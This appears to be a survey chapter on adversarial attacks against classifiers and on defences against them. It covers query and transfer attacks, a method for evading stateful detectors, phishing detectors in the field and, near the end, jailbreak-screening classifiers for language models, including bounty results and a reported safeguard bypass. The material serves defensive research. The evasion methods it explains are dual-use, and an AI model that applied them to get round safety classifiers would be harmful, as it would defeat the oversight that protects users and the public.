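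Chen, Carlini and Wagner recommended combining stateful detection with ensemble adversarial training, in which the developer trains the network on attacks made against several other networks. The table gives error rates on clean CIFAR-10 images and success rates for attacks transferred from an ordinary network at a radius of 0.05.

| Target network | Clean error | One-step attack | High-confidence attack, any wrong class | High-confidence attack, chosen class |
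|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.8% | 73.8% | 59.1% | 18.8% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 14.6% | 14.4% | 16.4% | 1.0% |

With this training, the transferred attacks caused hardly more errors than the clean images. These figures may overstate the protection, because the substitute was an ordinary network, and Mądry and colleagues found that attacks made on a robust substitute transfer better to robust targets. The training didn't stop direct searches. The boundary-following attack still succeeded 95% of the time, with about 20,000 queries and 391 detections.

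Attackers can combine the two approaches by using a substitute's gradients to guide a search on the target. In one early version, the attacker queried 8,192 points far enough from the image to avoid most detections and trained a small substitute on the target's outputs. The attack succeeded only 14% of the time, but it triggered 82 detections instead of hundreds.

### Hiding scores, limiting queries and keeping secrets

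Hiding the probabilities forces attackers to use more queries. On CIFAR-10, label-only NES needed 325,200 queries to reach a chosen wrong class within a radius of 0.05, compared with about 900 for the version that uses probabilities. But better label-only attacks have removed most of this protection, especially when the attacker will accept any wrong class.

Hiding scores matters more for a service that bans users through stateful detection. Chen, Carlini and Wagner showed that an attacker who sees probabilities can estimate the model's output for an image without sending anything close to it. The attacker sends two points on a line leading away from the image, at distances d and d + ε, and extends the trend back to the image. If the model returns probabilities of 0.62 and 0.61, and d is ten times ε, the estimate is 0.62 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.72. This works because networks are often nearly linear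 over short distances. The method allowed the NES attack to get past their detector. The two points are close to each other, so the method should be harder to use against Blacklight, which needs only one similar earlier query to detect an attack.

Query limits hinder an attack in proportion to the number of queries it needs. They can stop an attack that takes 300,000 queries, but not one that takes 20 or one developed on a substitute model. They also don't stop an attacker who will accept any misclassified image. If the classifier is 92% accurate, that attacker needs to try only about 13 ordinary photographs on average.

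Keeping details of a detector secret delays an attacker who has to discover them. Chen, Carlini and Wagner kept the similarity encoder secret and calculated that each ban reveals at most about 5.6 bits of information about it, so copying it would probably take thousands of accounts. OARS doesn't need to copy the encoder, because it only has to learn how different two queries must be to avoid detection. The proofs about private information don't apply here either, since they assume that the attacker sees no rejections before submitting an input.

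A service could hide its rejections by returning random labels, but Feng and colleagues point out that the attacker might recognise these labels from their distribution. Worse, a customer who sent the same photograph twice could get a wrong label the second time, which amounts to an adversarial example with no change to the image.

Randomly altering each image before classifying it can also disrupt a label-only search, because the same query may get different answers. The attacker then has to repeat queries and average the results, and a stateful detector is well suited to detecting this repetition. An attacker can also avoid that problem by using a substitute model. Mahmood and colleagues tested nine defences, four of which used random alterations. Seven of the nine added little security, including at least two of those four.

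## Evidence from detectors in commercial use

Laboratory attackers study one defence at length, usually with a fixed perturbation radius. Criminals want money or access, and can often observe little of the system that blocks them. Field studies suggest that simple tricks are enough for most of them, but reveal little about how a commercial detector would perform against an optimised attack.

### Phishing pages at the edge of detection

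A phishing page imitates a well-known company's website to steal passwords or card details. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) investigated whether real attackers optimise such pages against detectors. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They then asked a security company for data from its deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand.

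Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Apruzzese and colleagues looked for signs of evasion in a small subset of the rest. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reprints the counts for 100 pages. The company's name appeared in a different style on 25 of them, the logo was blurry on 23, and 16 had no company name at all. Phishers have known such tricks for decades. The counts don't establish intent, since only the phisher could say whether a blurry logo was meant to fool the detector or was just careless work.

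The way the company drew the sample matters more. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, describe how a detector of this type works at a large security company:

1. The detector compares a page with the genuine websites of the brands it tracks. If the page is identical to one of them, it passes.
2. Otherwise, the detector computes its confidence that the page imitates each brand, and keeps the highest value.
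3. If that value is high, the detector blocks the page. If it is low, the page passes. If it is in between, the page goes into a queue for a human analyst.

The company wants few false alarms, so the detector doesn't block pages in the middle range, which lets some phishing pages reach users. The 9,000 pages were close to the decision boundary, so the study covers the detector's low-confidence errors. It would have missed a successful high-confidence attack, in which the detector confidently judges a phishing page harmless.

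Phishers have no fixed limit on how much they can change a page, but the page must still fool people. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people pages that had evaded the commercial detector, without mentioning phishing. Some pages deceived almost everyone, including IT experts, while others were easy to recognise as phishing. Yuan and colleagues tested 470 people who knew the study was about phishing. Participants recognised more than 80% of the pages with added typos, but only 27% of those with small images added at the bottom of a long page, where few people would look. They also recognised pages that had evaded the commercial detector more often than ordinary phishing pages, so phishers may have deceived fewer people by evading the detector.

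*A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails* has the opposite gap, because its sample lacks emails that got past the security layers and also fooled the recipient. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues collected the messages from five companies over ten months. Each had passed every security layer before its recipient reported it.

### Why attackers choose simple methods

A detector is usually one part of a larger system. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom works for Facebook's parent company, describe a four-layer spam filter at Facebook. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that need many queries, and some of their methods don't involve machine learning. Few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The response is delayed and depends on several layers, so spammers may not learn which action triggered it, which should hinder query attacks.

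The number of queries also measures only part of the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector using as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but were the last of the leading teams to submit. The third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of an optimisation method. The faster team's approach might well be cheaper for a criminal.

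Attackers therefore have little reason to compute gradients while a blurred logo works, so the lack of known gradient-based attacks doesn't show that detectors would withstand them. Attackers could turn to gradients if defenders block the simple tricks or if optimised attacks become cheaper. In 2025, AI agents were already attacking published image defences for a few dollars each. Apruzzese and colleagues also accept that some real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

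*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tested a commercial system with GCG, an attack that uses the gradient to choose which positions in the input to change and which values to put there. At each step, GCG tries several candidate changes and keeps the best. Trying more candidates per step improved the attack only up to a point, because the gradient had already identified the most important positions. According to the paper, an attacker who can't compute gradients could run a similar search with random candidates.

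*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) warns against treating every such experiment as evidence of a real threat. Its review of supposed real-world attacks found that academics had carried out some of them without malice, and that it was unclear who else would want to. That objection is weaker for malware, since criminals have an obvious reason to get it past a detector.

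### Classifiers that screen language models

Language models face a similar problem with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it would normally refuse. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work for most harmful questions in a field. Anthropic uses classifiers separate from its Claude models to screen conversations for these attacks.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early version of the company's jailbreak classifiers. Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, used Claude to generate examples of each, and trained one classifier for users' prompts and another for the model's answers. In a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%. They also increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points,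 or about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, a difference that could have been due to chance. The prompts included attacks designed to evade classifiers, but the set was fixed, so the attacks didn't adapt to the defence.

Anthropic also paid people to attack the system. In the first programme, 183 participants spent over 3,000 hours on a prototype, and none found a jailbreak that worked for all ten test questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking an improved version in a public challenge. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

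The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to test the answer in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate suspicious users and update the defence. But a well-funded group might put in far more effort than people competing for prizes of $10,000 or $20,000.

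### A cheaper second generation

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the cost by screening in two stages. The first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads Claude's internal values as it writes. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language model trained as a classifier reads the whole exchange. The final score is a weighted average of the two logits:

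z = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

For example, if the probe gives +2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is −0.25, so the second stage can outweigh a false alarm from the first. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage only identifies sensitive topics such as biology.

The table compares this system with three earlier designs. An attack is high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons-related questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

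| Design | Relative computing cost | Test queries | High-risk attacks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The last design is clearly cheaper, adding only about 1% to the cost of running the model. Its gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few high-risk attacks. If it were no better than the first design, the expected number of high-risk attacks in 198,000 queries would be 3.7. Assuming independent queries, testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time.

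Paid testers may also miss attacks. In the bounty programme, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage design that had no probe. Experts outside the programme did, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that wrong refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. That comparison overstates the improvement. In the paper's table, the earlier type of system refused 0.073% of real traffic, so the reduction is about a third, and two of the other designs refused even less. The 0.05% includes any correct refusals, so the false-positive rate is at most 0.05%, far below the 1% that Carlini and Wagner thought was probably too high. The narrow range of forbidden topics probably helps keep the rate low.

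Jailbreaks can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and 49% under another, both of the kind that had worked against the older classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues think this difference suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate the model's internal activations than its answers. White-box attackers have manipulated the activations of image classifiers, but they could compute gradients, which Claude's users can't do. The probe's resistance to attack may therefore depend on Anthropic keeping the model's parameters secret. The proof that no fast filter can protect every language model doesn't rule out an effective probe built for one particular model.

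### A weaker model instead of a refusal

Most filters for harmful requests lead to a refusal because there is no correct answer to recover, whereas an image defence can try to recover the correct label. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes an alternative that the company introduced in June 2026. If a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers instead, and the user is told.

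With this arrangement, a false positive gives the user a somewhat worse answer instead of no answer. As in the theory of rejection penalties, a lower penalty makes it reasonable to flag more inputs. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers cautious. They affected just under 5% of sessions on average, and most questions about biology and chemistry went to the weaker model. The 5% figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% above, because one session can contain many queries and the new classifiers cover more topics.

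The effect can be larger for demanding work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on a test called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8. The overall rate of 22.0% implies that the classifiers diverted about 15% of the tasks. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure how much diversion lowered the score.

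When a flagged request is harmful, the protection depends on how capable the weaker model is. Anthropic later switched the fallback to Opus 5, which it describes as less capable in biology than Fable 5. If the classifier misses a harmful request, the stronger model answers it, so the fallback provides no protection.

Anthropic initially hid one of Fable 5's safeguards, which covered requests about developing advanced language models. According to Fortune (2026), the company then apologised and made it visible. Hiding a safeguard gives attackers less feedback, but honest users can't tell when it has affected their answers.

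### Defences that change during the study

Before the launch of Fable 5, outside testers in a bounty programme spent over 1,000 hours on its classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Another partner tried harmful requests with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. This test, like the one with 10,000 prompts in 2025, used fixed attacks. Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to detect before anyone uses them widely. It keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests, much as stateful detectors do for images.

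On June 12, 2026, shortly after the launch, Anthropic suspended access to the model because of a US export control directive. UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* reports that Amazon had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had not exposed any ability unique to the new models, but trained a better classifier to detect the technique. Government researchers tested the old and new versions and confirmed that the new one blocked the technique. Anthropic then restored access.

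That test covers one known technique. Hosseini and colleagues' retrained image detector also caught most known attacks but missed nearly all new ones aimed at it. Chen, Kur and colleagues similarly warn in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) that classifiers trained on known unsafe examples may miss new kinds of attack.

Frequent updates also make it hard to measure a commercial defence over time. Anthropic has kept changing the safeguards since launch, so the results of the original bounty programme don't necessarily apply to later versions. If the number of detected attacks falls after an update, the new classifier may have stopped them, but attackers may also have switched to another service or found a method it doesn't detect.
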